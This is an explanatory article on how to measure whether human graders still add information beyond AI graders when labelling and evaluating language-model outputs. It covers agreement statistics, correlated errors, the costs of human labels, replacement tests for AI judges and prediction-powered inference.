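# How to measure when human graders stop adding useful signal

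## What does a human grader add, and what would it mean to stop adding it?

Companies that build large language models pay people, called graders, to judge what the models produce. They use the judgments to train the next version of a model and to compare models. A model that does the same job is an AI grader. Human graders range from crowd workers to physicians and lawyers. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

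Using human graders made sense while people were better than models at the tasks being graded, but on many tasks they no longer are. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on experts to teach their models new things, and that this is getting harder. At some point on a given task, human judgments may stop helping or start to mislead, and developers who pay for them would want to know when. That point is hard to measure, partly because developers can easily measure something else instead.

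### Where human judgments enter

The best-known kind of judgment is the preference comparison, in which a grader reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives a response a number predicting how much people would like it. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that get high numbers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this procedure, points out that the response a grader picks need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Comparisons are also used for scoring. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by people and by models, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

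A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of criteria. Lambert gives a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Some of the criteria need only counting (are there exactly five?) and others need taste (does the answer convey mystery?). An answer key is simpler still. Experts write down the correct answer to each question once, and a program compares every model's answer with it, so any mistake in the key is repeated for every model tested.

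Humans also check AI graders. A developer who has a model grade thousands of outputs will ask people to regrade a sample. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, reports that its AI grader has an error rate of 3.8% per criterion, measured against the majority verdict of human raters.

That majority verdict is a gold label, meaning the judgment treated as true when someone scores a grader, whatever its source. Calling a judgment a gold label doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. The criteria in MKA concern things like computed values and required fields, and the human raters were almost unanimous, so the gold label there is probably close to the truth. In GDPval, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a gold label from one expert would conflict with another expert's verdict in more than a quarter of cases. The AI grader agreed with the experts 66% of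 the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

### Average accuracy and added signal

The added signal of human grading is the improvement in a label, a score or a trained model from adding human judgments to the best available AI judgments. Discussions of it tend to conflate three questions: whether the person is less accurate than the model on average, whether the person's judgment provides information that the model's doesn't, and whether that information is worth its cost.

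Average accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, but the result depends on which people the model is compared with. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide to building machine-learning systems, Ng (2022) imagines a set of x-ray images on which an untrained person errs 15% of the time, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team that discusses each image 2%. A model with a 4% error rate would be more accurate than the experienced doctor but less accurate than the team.

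Whether the judgment carries information is a matter of conditional probability. Write Y for the truth, M for the model's label and H for the human's label. The human adds no information when

P(Y | M, H) = P(Y | M),

that is, when somebody who already knows the model's label learns nothing more about the truth from the human's. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned a condition of this kind into a statistical test and ran it on the records of 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals have a standard risk score for such patients, which combines nine measurements. The physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time. Simply admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time.

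On average, the physicians are much less accurate than the score. But Alur and colleagues paired patients whose nine measurements were identical and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the decisions carried no information beyond those measurements, a swap should help about as often as it hurts. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and 2 made them better, so the physicians were picking up something that the score missed.

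The physicians' accuracy was low partly because they chose to admit 86% of patients, and so missed almost nobody who needed care. They had also met the patients and could ask about blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A grader who reads the same text as the model has no such extra information, so anything the grader adds has to come from knowledge or judgment that the model lacks.

### A model at 90% and graders at 75%

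Suppose a model answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, each human grader does so 75% of the time, and the errors of the model and the graders are all independent of one another. When a grader contradicts the model, exactly one of them is right. The model is right and the grader wrong on 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of items, and the grader is right and the model wrong on 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. They therefore disagree on 30% of items, and the grader is right in 7.5/30 = 25% of those disagreements. The same method works when several graders all contradict the model.

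| Graders, all against the model | Model right, graders wrong | Model wrong, graders right | Chance that the graders are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.5% of items | 7.5% of items | 25% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 75% |

One grader's disagreement never justifies overturning the model. If two graders disagree with it, the two sides are equally likely to be right, and if three do, the model is probably wrong. A developer who overturns the model whenever three graders all disagree with it raises accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. Using five graders and requiring at least four to disagree raises it to 94.9%. But a majority vote of those five graders, without the model, is right only 89.6% of the time, so a developer who compared only the panel's accuracy with the model's would drop graders who could have improved the results.

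The lone grader's label still helps in deciding what deserves a second look, because agreement raises the chance that the model is right from 90% to 96% and disagreement lowers it to 75%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of a signal as the drop in expected loss when an ideal decision-maker who already has the other signal also receives this one. (The paper defines it for an AI's advice to a human, but the roles can be exchanged.) The grader's marginal value therefore depends on what the developer does with the label. If the loss counts wrong final labels, the value is exactly zero, because the lone grader never changes a final label. Under log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence in a probability, the value equals the mutual information, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty. Here that is about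 0.07 bits, out of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain after the model's label.

Ng's book has an older and simpler rule, that comparison with people stays useful as long as there are "examples where humans are right and your algorithm is wrong". If people mistranscribe 10% of audio clips and a speech recogniser 8%, for example, people might still be better at transcribing very fast speech. The graders in the 90%/75% example meet this condition, since each of them is right where the model is wrong on 7.5% of items. But the reverse happens three times as often, and you can't tell from a single label which case it is. Meeting Ng's condition therefore shows that human graders could add something, but using what they add takes a panel or, as with fast speech, some way to recognise beforehand the items on which people do better.

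### When graders make the same mistakes

All of this arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, and real errors seldom are. Suppose the three graders learned their subject from the same textbook, which contains a mistake. On items affected by that mistake, their three votes count as only one, and a single vote against the model is right only a quarter of the time. A developer who accepts their unanimous vote over the model's label will replace correct labels with wrong ones.

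Errors that graders share with the model are harder to notice because they produce no disagreement. If a false claim is all over the web, the model has probably learned it and the graders have probably read it, so the panel approves the model's wrong answer. A panel can improve the labels only on items the model gets wrong, and shared errors make the panel wrong on those same items.

According to *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, a vote among n voters whose votes have correlation γ settles as sharply as a vote among n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. Most measurements so far concern panels of AI graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its AI graders were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.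 The paper estimated that the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. On a test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed a question tended to pick the same wrong option.

People do this as well. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared two ways of marking objects in remote-sensing images: independent annotators who voted, and a single annotator whose work others reviewed. Voting was more accurate overall but missed objects just as often, probably because whole groups overlook the same shaded or low-contrast objects.

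The best figures on errors that people share with models come from forecasting. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data, and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Some of the 0.96 likely reflects the task, since an event that surprises everybody pushes everybody's error in the same direction. Still, combining the human and AI forecasts with a rule that guards against an unreliable AI signal gave no improvement over well-calibrated human forecasts on ForecastBench and only a small one on the experiments.

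Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is biased but has little noise. If that is right, it favors using panels of human graders, because averaging their judgments reduces noise but not bias. The missed objects in the remote-sensing images show why the assumption of little human bias has to be checked for each task.

### What the information costs

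Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgment at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI judgment at under a cent. In the 90%/75% example, a developer can save labels by asking a second grader only when the first contradicts the model, and a third only when both do. This takes about 1.4 labels per item and yields a net 2.8 corrections per hundred items, or about 50 human labels per correction. At Lambert's prices, each correction costs roughly $50 to $500, and more if the graders share errors.

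Whether this is worth the money depends on how the label is used. It is too expensive for one training example among a million, but good value for an answer key that will score models for years. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's AI data companies, describes model developers who now calculate the return on the data they buy and run ablations, training with and without a dataset to see what it contributed.

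### Facts and preferences

So far Y has stood for a truth that doesn't depend on what the graders think. Some tasks have such a truth, like judging whether a drug dose is safe or a proof is valid. Lambert's example of a task without one is choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models. If the developer wants poems that readers like, the readers' preference is the right answer.

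A model can outdo individual graders even on questions of taste. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the first of two poems. A reader chosen at random matches the majority 70% of the time, while a model that has learned the majority's taste may match it nearly always, so one more reader's vote on that pair adds little. But the model cannot replace readers as the standard, because preferences drift, as Lambert notes, and only new human judgments can show that they have. On a factual task, people could in principle become unnecessary, because a laboratory result or a computer-checked proof can serve as the standard instead.

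Many real comparisons involve both preference and fact. A patient comparing two medical answers is the authority on which is easier to follow but not on which dose is correct, and a single click on "better" merges both opinions. Human judgments on such a task may stay useful for tone long after they stop being useful for accuracy, and a combined score will hide that loss.

### Scoring both parties without a better truth

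Every quantity above, from the 75% to the correlation between errors, assumes that somebody knows Y. Alur and colleagues knew it because they could see afterwards which patients had needed urgent treatment, died or come back. People who grade AI outputs rarely get such an outcome. To measure how often the model and the grader are each right, an evaluator needs a source of truth better than either, but on the hardest tasks the grader was supposed to be that source.

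Errors in the gold labels favor whichever party makes the same errors. If the labels come from a panel that is right on 95% of items, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that reproduces the panel's mistakes scores 100%. If the labels come from the model itself, human graders add nothing by construction. Given enough items, mediocre gold labels could still rank the model and the human graders correctly if the labels' errors were unrelated to those of either. But gold labels usually come from people with training similar to the graders', so their errors are related to the graders' errors.

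Jan Leike, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, described it in a talk (Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) as a yes-or-no classification task without access to the labels. Researchers have so far avoided the problem by running an experiment to see what happens, or by paying someone more expert for better labels. He argued that neither approach scales, because nobody wants to find out by experiment whether an AI agent harms a person, and the supply of better experts eventually runs out. One substitute he favours is to deliberately plant a flaw in a response. Researchers can then be fairly sure that the altered version is worse without knowing how good the original was. He concedes that it is difficult to make the planted flaws resemble the ones that models produce on their own.

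## What does agreement between graders show?

Researchers who have no gold label better than the graders themselves usually measure inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often independent graders give the same judgment. It requires only a second label per item, and two formal tests of whether an AI grader can replace a human one rely on it. Frequent disagreement limits how accurate the graders can be, but they can agree often at any level of accuracy.

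### Correcting for chance

Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 84 answers, both fail 4, and each fails 6 that the other passes. Their raw agreement is 88%.

That sounds high, but each grader passes 90 of the 100 answers, so they would often agree even if neither read anything. Two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, for a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

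κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Someone who passed every answer without reading it would agree with each of the two graders 90% of the time, more often than the two agree with each other, but would have a kappa of 0 with either. Kappa is low here because the graders disagree about which answers are bad. Of the 16 answers that at least one of them failed, both failed only 4.

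The same number of splits gives a very different kappa if half of the answers are bad:

| Mix of answers | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly good | 84 | 4 | 12 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Half good | 44 | 44 | 12 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |

So kappas from different tasks aren't directly comparable, and it helps to know the mix of answers behind each. For *MKA*, the benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, the AI grader and the human experts each passed about 70% of the criteria, so they would be expected to agree on 57.6% of them by chance. They agreed on 96.2%, which gives a kappa of 0.91.

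Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of labels on the same item. The expected disagreement is the average you would get if you shuffled all the labels among the items. For the two graders above, these are 0.12 and 0.18, so alpha is also 0.33 (or 0.34 with a small-sample correction). Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of graders, with missing labels, and with rating scales where 4 versus 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Weighted kappa handles such scales for two graders.

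### Why graders disagree

When two graders disagree on a factual yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Graders who agree 88% of the time are therefore at most 94% accurate on average. In *GDPval*, experts agreed on 71% of comparisons between pieces of professional work. If every comparison had one right answer, their average accuracy was at most 85.5% by the same reasoning.

It's doubtful that every comparison in *GDPval* had one correct winner. The experts considered structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness, and the models differed on these things. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Two accountants could consistently pick different winners if one cares most about the numbers and the other about presentation. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for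 the experts' disagreement, since they spent over an hour on the average comparison and wrote detailed justifications.

Low agreement can mean that the task is hard, that the rubric is vague, or that the graders want different things. A single agreement figure doesn't distinguish between these causes, but comparing figures across questions can help. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and the other offers support. The experts used four questionnaires with 21 questions in total, but only one questionnaire for each conversation.

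The weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Agreement was high on questions that a grader could answer by pointing to something in the text. For example, all three pairs of experts had a kappa of at least 0.74 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences and feelings. Two of the three pairs had a kappa below 0.3 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those feelings. Kumar and colleagues attributed the low agreement to questions that make graders guess what the writer intended or how the reader felt, neither of which is visible in a transcript. Surprisingly, the lowest kappa was for whether replies were easy to understand. This may be the effect shown in the first row of the table, since most replies in a text chat are probably easy to understand.

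The experts' disagreements were also mostly reasonable. On one of the questionnaires, no expert called a reply dismissive while another said it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. But in 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. The experts thought one reply, which included the words "we all wish things were different", brushed the problem aside. Four crowd workers each read it differently, and one said it validated the person's emotions.

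Kumar and colleagues gave their experts little or no training on the questionnaires and regard the agreement they found as a lower bound. Communication researchers normally have graders practise together until they agree well enough. This probably makes graders more accurate, but some of the added agreement may only reflect shared conventions, which could be wrong.

### What a strict rubric does to agreement

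Two studies from 2026 show how much scores depend on who writes the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark built on business school cases. They asked three people who had graded such cases to write their own rubrics and then grade the same AI answers. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. The graders often gave the same answer different scores.

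An AI grader with its own rubric also scored these answers. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with the human scores, and 40% were within ten percentage points of them. Yet when the human graders reviewed the AI grader's scores, they called 96% acceptable or mainly acceptable. They seem to have considered a fairly wide range of scores defensible for an open-ended business question. The comparison covers only ten answers, so these figures could easily change with more data.

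*MKA* instead gave all graders the same strict rubric, in which each criterion states the value, tolerance or property that the work must have. Three experts, who didn't know which model had produced the work, checked 50 deliverables, and pairs of them agreed 99.8% of the time. The sample left out the low-weight criteria and some redundant checks on high-scoring work, so the figure doesn't describe the whole rubric, but agreement was still much higher than in the business cases.

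The strict rubric moves judgment from the graders to the expert who writes it, who decides which figures are correct and which requirements matter. If the rubric lists a building's floor area as 420 square metres and the true figure is 240, three careful graders will agree that a correct answer fails. MKA has some protection against this, because a second expert reviewed every task and the human graders could see the input files. But the 99.8% agreement mainly shows that people apply the rubric in the same way, and it would be about as high if some of the expected values were wrong.

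### When graders agree and are wrong

Shared errors can also come from the graders themselves. In the empathy study, crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Averaging the ratings of more crowd workers would not remove this difference.

Whether the difference is an error depends on whose ratings are used as the gold label. Kumar and colleagues also had some ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the questions, the crowd workers matched those ratings better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. If the aim is to predict whether somebody felt supported, the experts may be the ones who shared a bias. Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation, that support-seekers and crowd workers both inflate their ratings out of politeness. The experts would agree with each other equally well in either case, so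 their agreement can't show which explanation is right.

AI graders also make more errors in one direction than the other. Measured against the majority of human experts, the AI grader in *MKA* wrongly passed 2.4% of criteria and wrongly failed 1.4%, so it made the work look slightly better than it was. That bias is small, but a grader with good overall agreement could still have a larger bias toward particular models.

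### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

With at least three graders, it's possible to estimate each one's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for dealing with errors in patient records. Their model treats the true label of each item as unknown and gives every grader separate error rates, such as how often the grader passes a bad answer and how often the grader fails a good one. The fitting procedure goes back and forth between the labels and the error rates:

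1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates against it.
3. Use those error rates to weight the graders' votes, and recompute the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose each grader has a single accuracy p on yes-or-no items, and write s = 2p − 1, so that s is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect grader. If errors are independent, two graders agree on a fraction (1 + s₁s₂)/2 of the items. Now suppose that graders 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, graders 1 and 3 agree 66%, and graders 2 and 3 agree 62%. Then s₁s₂ = 0.48, s₁s₃ = 0.32 and s₂s₃ = 0.24, which gives

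s₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So s₁ is 0.8, and the first grader is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate. We can calculate these accuracies without gold labels, assuming only that the graders do better than chance.

If all the experts in *GDPval* are equally good and every comparison has a right answer, this arithmetic puts the experts at about 82% accuracy and the AI grader at about 75%. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with the AI grader 66% of the time, so a gap of 5 points in agreement becomes a gap of nearly 8 points in accuracy. A perfect AI grader would agree with these experts 82% of the time, so the experts' agreement with each other isn't the upper limit for an AI grader.

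The most important assumption is that graders' errors are independent of each other once the true label is known. Shared errors violate it. Suppose a common misconception makes three graders all wrong on 20% of the items, and on the rest each is independently right 90% of the time. Each grader's real accuracy is 72%. But any two of them agree on 85.6% of the items, because they always agree where the misconception misleads them, and the equations then estimate each grader's accuracy at 92%. With three graders and a single accuracy for each, this wrong estimate fits the observed agreement perfectly, so the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the labels alone.

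The misconception makes the estimate for a better grader even less accurate. A perfect AI grader would agree with each of these people 72% of the time, and the same equations would estimate its accuracy at 76%, well below their estimates for the people, even though it outperforms them.

### Holding out one grader at a time

A developer who wants to replace a human grader needs a decision rule, which neither kappa nor estimated accuracy provides. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule that needs at least three human graders and recommends having them label the same 50 to 100 items.

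The test holds out each grader in turn. Say the graders are A, B and C, and the test holds out A. On each item, it compares A's label and the AI grader's label with the labels from B and C, and whichever matches them better gets a point. If B and C both pass an answer, A fails it and the AI grader passes it, the point goes to the AI grader. If A and the AI grader match B and C equally well, both get a point. Dividing the points by the number of items gives a rate for each, and the AI grader beats A if

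AI grader's rate > A's rate − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The test then does the same for B and C, with a correction for running several comparisons. An AI grader that beats at least half of the human graders passes.

The allowance ε accounts for AI labels being cheaper. It is usually 0.1 when the human graders are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts. Given enough items, an AI grader can therefore "beat" an expert whose rate is up to 20 points higher. This may be a sensible way to decide what to buy, but a pass doesn't show that the AI grader is as good as the expert.

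Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

### Swapping one label per item

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all of the items. This is often impractical, because crowd workers may stop after a few items and preference data usually comes from a large pool of people who each make a handful of judgments. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected didn't meet the requirements of the existing tests. Their AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It works as follows:

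1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, as many as the dataset has, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels. These are the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three, chosen at random, with the AI grader's label. This gives a mixed panel.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha over all the human panels (Rₕ) and over all the mixed panels (Rₘ).
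5. Add a margin ε to the difference, giving Rₘ − Rₕ + ε.
6. Repeat the whole process a few hundred times. The AI grader passes if the 5th percentile of these results is above zero.

The margin is

ε = c × (k꜀/k) × (1 − Rₕ)

where k is the number of labels on a panel, k꜀ is the panel size for which the researchers set the constant c, and c is 0.1 by default. With panels of three, k꜀/k is 1, and the mixed panels may show at most 10% more disagreement than the human panels. If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels need an alpha above 0.56. If human alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

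A panel of three has three pairs of labels, and replacing one person with the AI grader changes two of them. If the AI grader uses each label about as often as people do, alpha changes by two-thirds of the gap between how well the AI grader agrees with people and how well people agree with each other. With a human alpha of 0.60, the AI grader's chance-corrected agreement with people must be above 0.54 to pass the test.

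The *GDPval* AI grader would fall very close to the test's threshold. If chance agreement is 50%, the experts' 71% agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected score of 0.42 and the AI grader's 66% to 0.32, while the test would require at least 0.33. Ties between deliverables would change these numbers somewhat. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, doesn't consider its AI grader a full substitute for the experts.

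### How often AI graders pass

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model accepts every kind of input, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 pairs, or 35.3%. With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95, or 47.3%. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because trying up to five prompts on the same data gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

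Both figures average over very different models. Eleven of the 18 were small open-weight models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, and most of these passed on few datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. That number is more relevant to a developer who would use the best available AI grader.

The results depended even more on the task than on the model. Every model tested passed at predicting the star rating from a restaurant review, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how intense the loneliness in a text was. On the loneliness task, the human graders had an alpha of 0.90, while the best mixed panels reached only 0.61 with the step-by-step prompt. The models may misjudge loneliness, or the three people who labelled the whole dataset may have shared conventions that aren't in the written guidelines.

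The mixed panels agreed more than the human panels did in 49 of the 71 passes, as you would expect if the AI grader makes fewer random errors than a typical person in the pool.

The test requires a lot of human grading. In simulations, it accepted 88% of the AI graders that were truly better than the people when there were 100 items, and 98% when there were 200. With only two possible labels, as in a preference comparison without ties, it accepted 82% even with 200 items. Three experts judging 200 comparisons each at the pace of the GDPval experts would need over 600 hours in total.

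### What a pass proves

The best real-world evidence for the AltRA-Test comes from a dataset of small photographs with gold labels. The average person was 94% accurate on it. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of a model and a prompt, and 9 were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of these passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So the test can work very well when the human majority is nearly always right, as it probably is about whether a photograph shows a cat or a truck.

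The graders with the shared misconception agree on 85.6% of the items, which is an alpha of 0.71 if half of the true labels are "pass". An AI grader with the same misconception and the same accuracy elsewhere would agree with them as often as they agree with each other, so given enough items it would pass the test, despite being wrong 28% of the time. A perfect AI grader would fail, because it would lower alpha from 0.71 to 0.53, and the margin is only 0.03.

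Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect errors that people and the AI grader share, but their simulations look more reassuring. They picked a tempting wrong label for each item and had graders choose it in half the cases where they would otherwise have made a random error. When both people and the AI grader were drawn to the tempting label, the test accepted AI graders that were worse than the people only 2% of the time. When only people were drawn to it, the test still accepted 91% of the better AI graders.

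The simulated graders each decided independently whether to err. Even with a tempting wrong label, most of them were right about most items, so the consensus stayed close to the truth. In the misconception example, by contrast, everybody errs on the same items, so the consensus on those items is wrong. Which case is closer to reality will vary by task, and you can't tell from the agreement data.

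A pass also means little when people barely agree with each other, because the margin grows with their disagreement. An AI grader that assigns labels at random removes the agreement in two of the three pairs on each panel, so alpha falls by two-thirds. With a human alpha of 0.60, that's a loss of 0.40 against a margin of 0.04. But with a human alpha of 0.05, the loss is 0.03 and the margin is 0.095, so the random grader can pass. In the simulations, random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, and passed between 62% and 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

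Five of their 20 datasets were below that level. In all five, people judged generated images, web pages, speech or video, and these judgments are similar to the preference data that developers buy for training. A dataset of preferences between text responses had an alpha of 0.28, not far above that level.

Human labels can still be useful when agreement of this kind is low, because a large panel can detect a preference that barely shows in the agreement between individuals. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two videos. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, and over many such pairs of videos alpha would be about 0.04, as in the text-to-video dataset. But the majority among 80 people would match the wider public's preference about 96% of the time. However, an AI grader that learned the majority's taste and one that labels at random could both pass.

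A model can also pass for the whole pool of raters but fail for some groups within it. One of the datasets has 123 people's ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues drew the panels separately from 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model, some failures are likely by chance. Agreement within the groups was about the same as in the whole pool (0.14 to 0.25, against 0.20), so most of the disagreement on this task seems to be between people in the same group.

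A model can pass the test without making human graders unnecessary, even where people agree reasonably well and share no errors. For example, the independent graders with 75% accuracy agree with each other 62.5% of the time and with the 90% accurate model 70% of the time, so the model would pass easily with enough items. Yet a panel of five such graders could still improve on the model's labels. The test shows that the model can replace one typical grader on a panel of three, but it doesn't measure what happens when the other two are removed.

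## How much is one more human label worth in an evaluation?

A developer whose AI grader has passed a replacement test still has to decide how many human labels to buy. An evaluation uses labels to estimate a number, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. The value of one more label is how much more accurate it makes that estimate.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. An estimate of its accuracy from 100 gold labels has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true accuracy because of random sampling. The 101st label lowers the standard error by 0.015 points. After 1,000 labels, the next one lowers it by 0.0005 points. An AI grader that scores answers at almost no cost can provide some of the same precision, so the developer needs fewer gold labels.

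### Correcting a cheap grader with a small sample

The usual way to combine the two is prediction-powered inference. The AI grader scores all N answers, people label a random sample of n of them, and the sample shows how far off the AI grader is:

estimate = average AI score on all N + average of (human label − AI score) on the n

Say the AI grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it passes 81% and people pass 74%. The AI grader is too lenient by 7 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 73%. This correction gives the right pass rate on average, however biased the AI grader is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct.

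With a poor AI grader, this estimate can be noisier than the human labels alone. A weight λ solves the problem:

estimate = human average on the n + λ × (AI average on all N − AI average on the n)

With λ = 1 this is the same formula as before, and with λ = 0 the AI scores have no effect. In the example, the AI grader's average was one point higher on the sample than on the whole set, which suggests the sample was slightly too easy. The weight λ determines how much of that point to subtract from the human average of 74%. The best λ is the slope of the line that best predicts the human labels from the AI scores.

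Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the benefit with a sample efficiency factor, which is the number of gold labels that would give the same precision without the AI grader, divided by the number actually used. If ρ is the correlation between the AI scores and the gold labels, the factor is

1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

and can never exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), however many answers the AI grader scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan studies. If a study would need 200 human ratings on their own and ρ² is 0.7, then 65 are enough when the AI grader also scores 2,000 items. Even with unlimited AI scores, the study would still need 60.

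High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because much of the agreement can be due to chance. A grader that agrees with the gold labels only by chance doesn't reduce the number of gold labels needed.

### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that an AI grader saves at most half of the gold labels, whatever unbiased correction is used, if the model under evaluation is right at least as often as the grader agrees with the gold labels, and the grader agrees with them at least half the time. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most two. They also proved that, with yes-or-no scores and random sampling, no other unbiased method beats prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

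Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. An AI grader that is no more accurate than the model will give at least 50 wrong verdicts. At best, it flags all 50 wrong answers and its only mistakes are flags on 50 right ones. Half of the 100 flagged answers are then right, as are all the unflagged ones. The variance of the gold labels is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 per answer without the flags and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 with them, or 53% as much. So ρ² is 0.47 and the factor is 1.9. If the model is more accurate and the grader matches its accuracy, the best-case factor gets closer to two without reaching it.

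Most AI graders are further from the limit, because they also miss wrong answers. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, the model is 90% accurate, the AI grader is 85% accurate, and their errors are independent. The AI grader passes an answer when it matches its own, so it passes 85% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, or 78% overall. Then

ρ² = (0.9/0.1) × (0.85 − 0.78)² / (0.78 × 0.22) ≈ 0.26

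and 100 gold labels do the work of about 135. The standard error falls from 3 points to 2.6.

Dorner and colleagues computed the factor for real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, by using one model's answers as the answer key for another. The factor stayed below two, and often far below, except when the strongest models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, a benchmark on which experts compared chatbot responses, they used GPT-4 as the AI grader, and the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. Using the AI grader's confidence instead of a plain yes or no helped a little. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how accurate the grader is relative to the model, so a better AI grader saves no more labels if the models it grades have improved just as much.

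The limit is looser if the AI grader is better than the model it grades. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to three quarters of the gold labels. A grader might be better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

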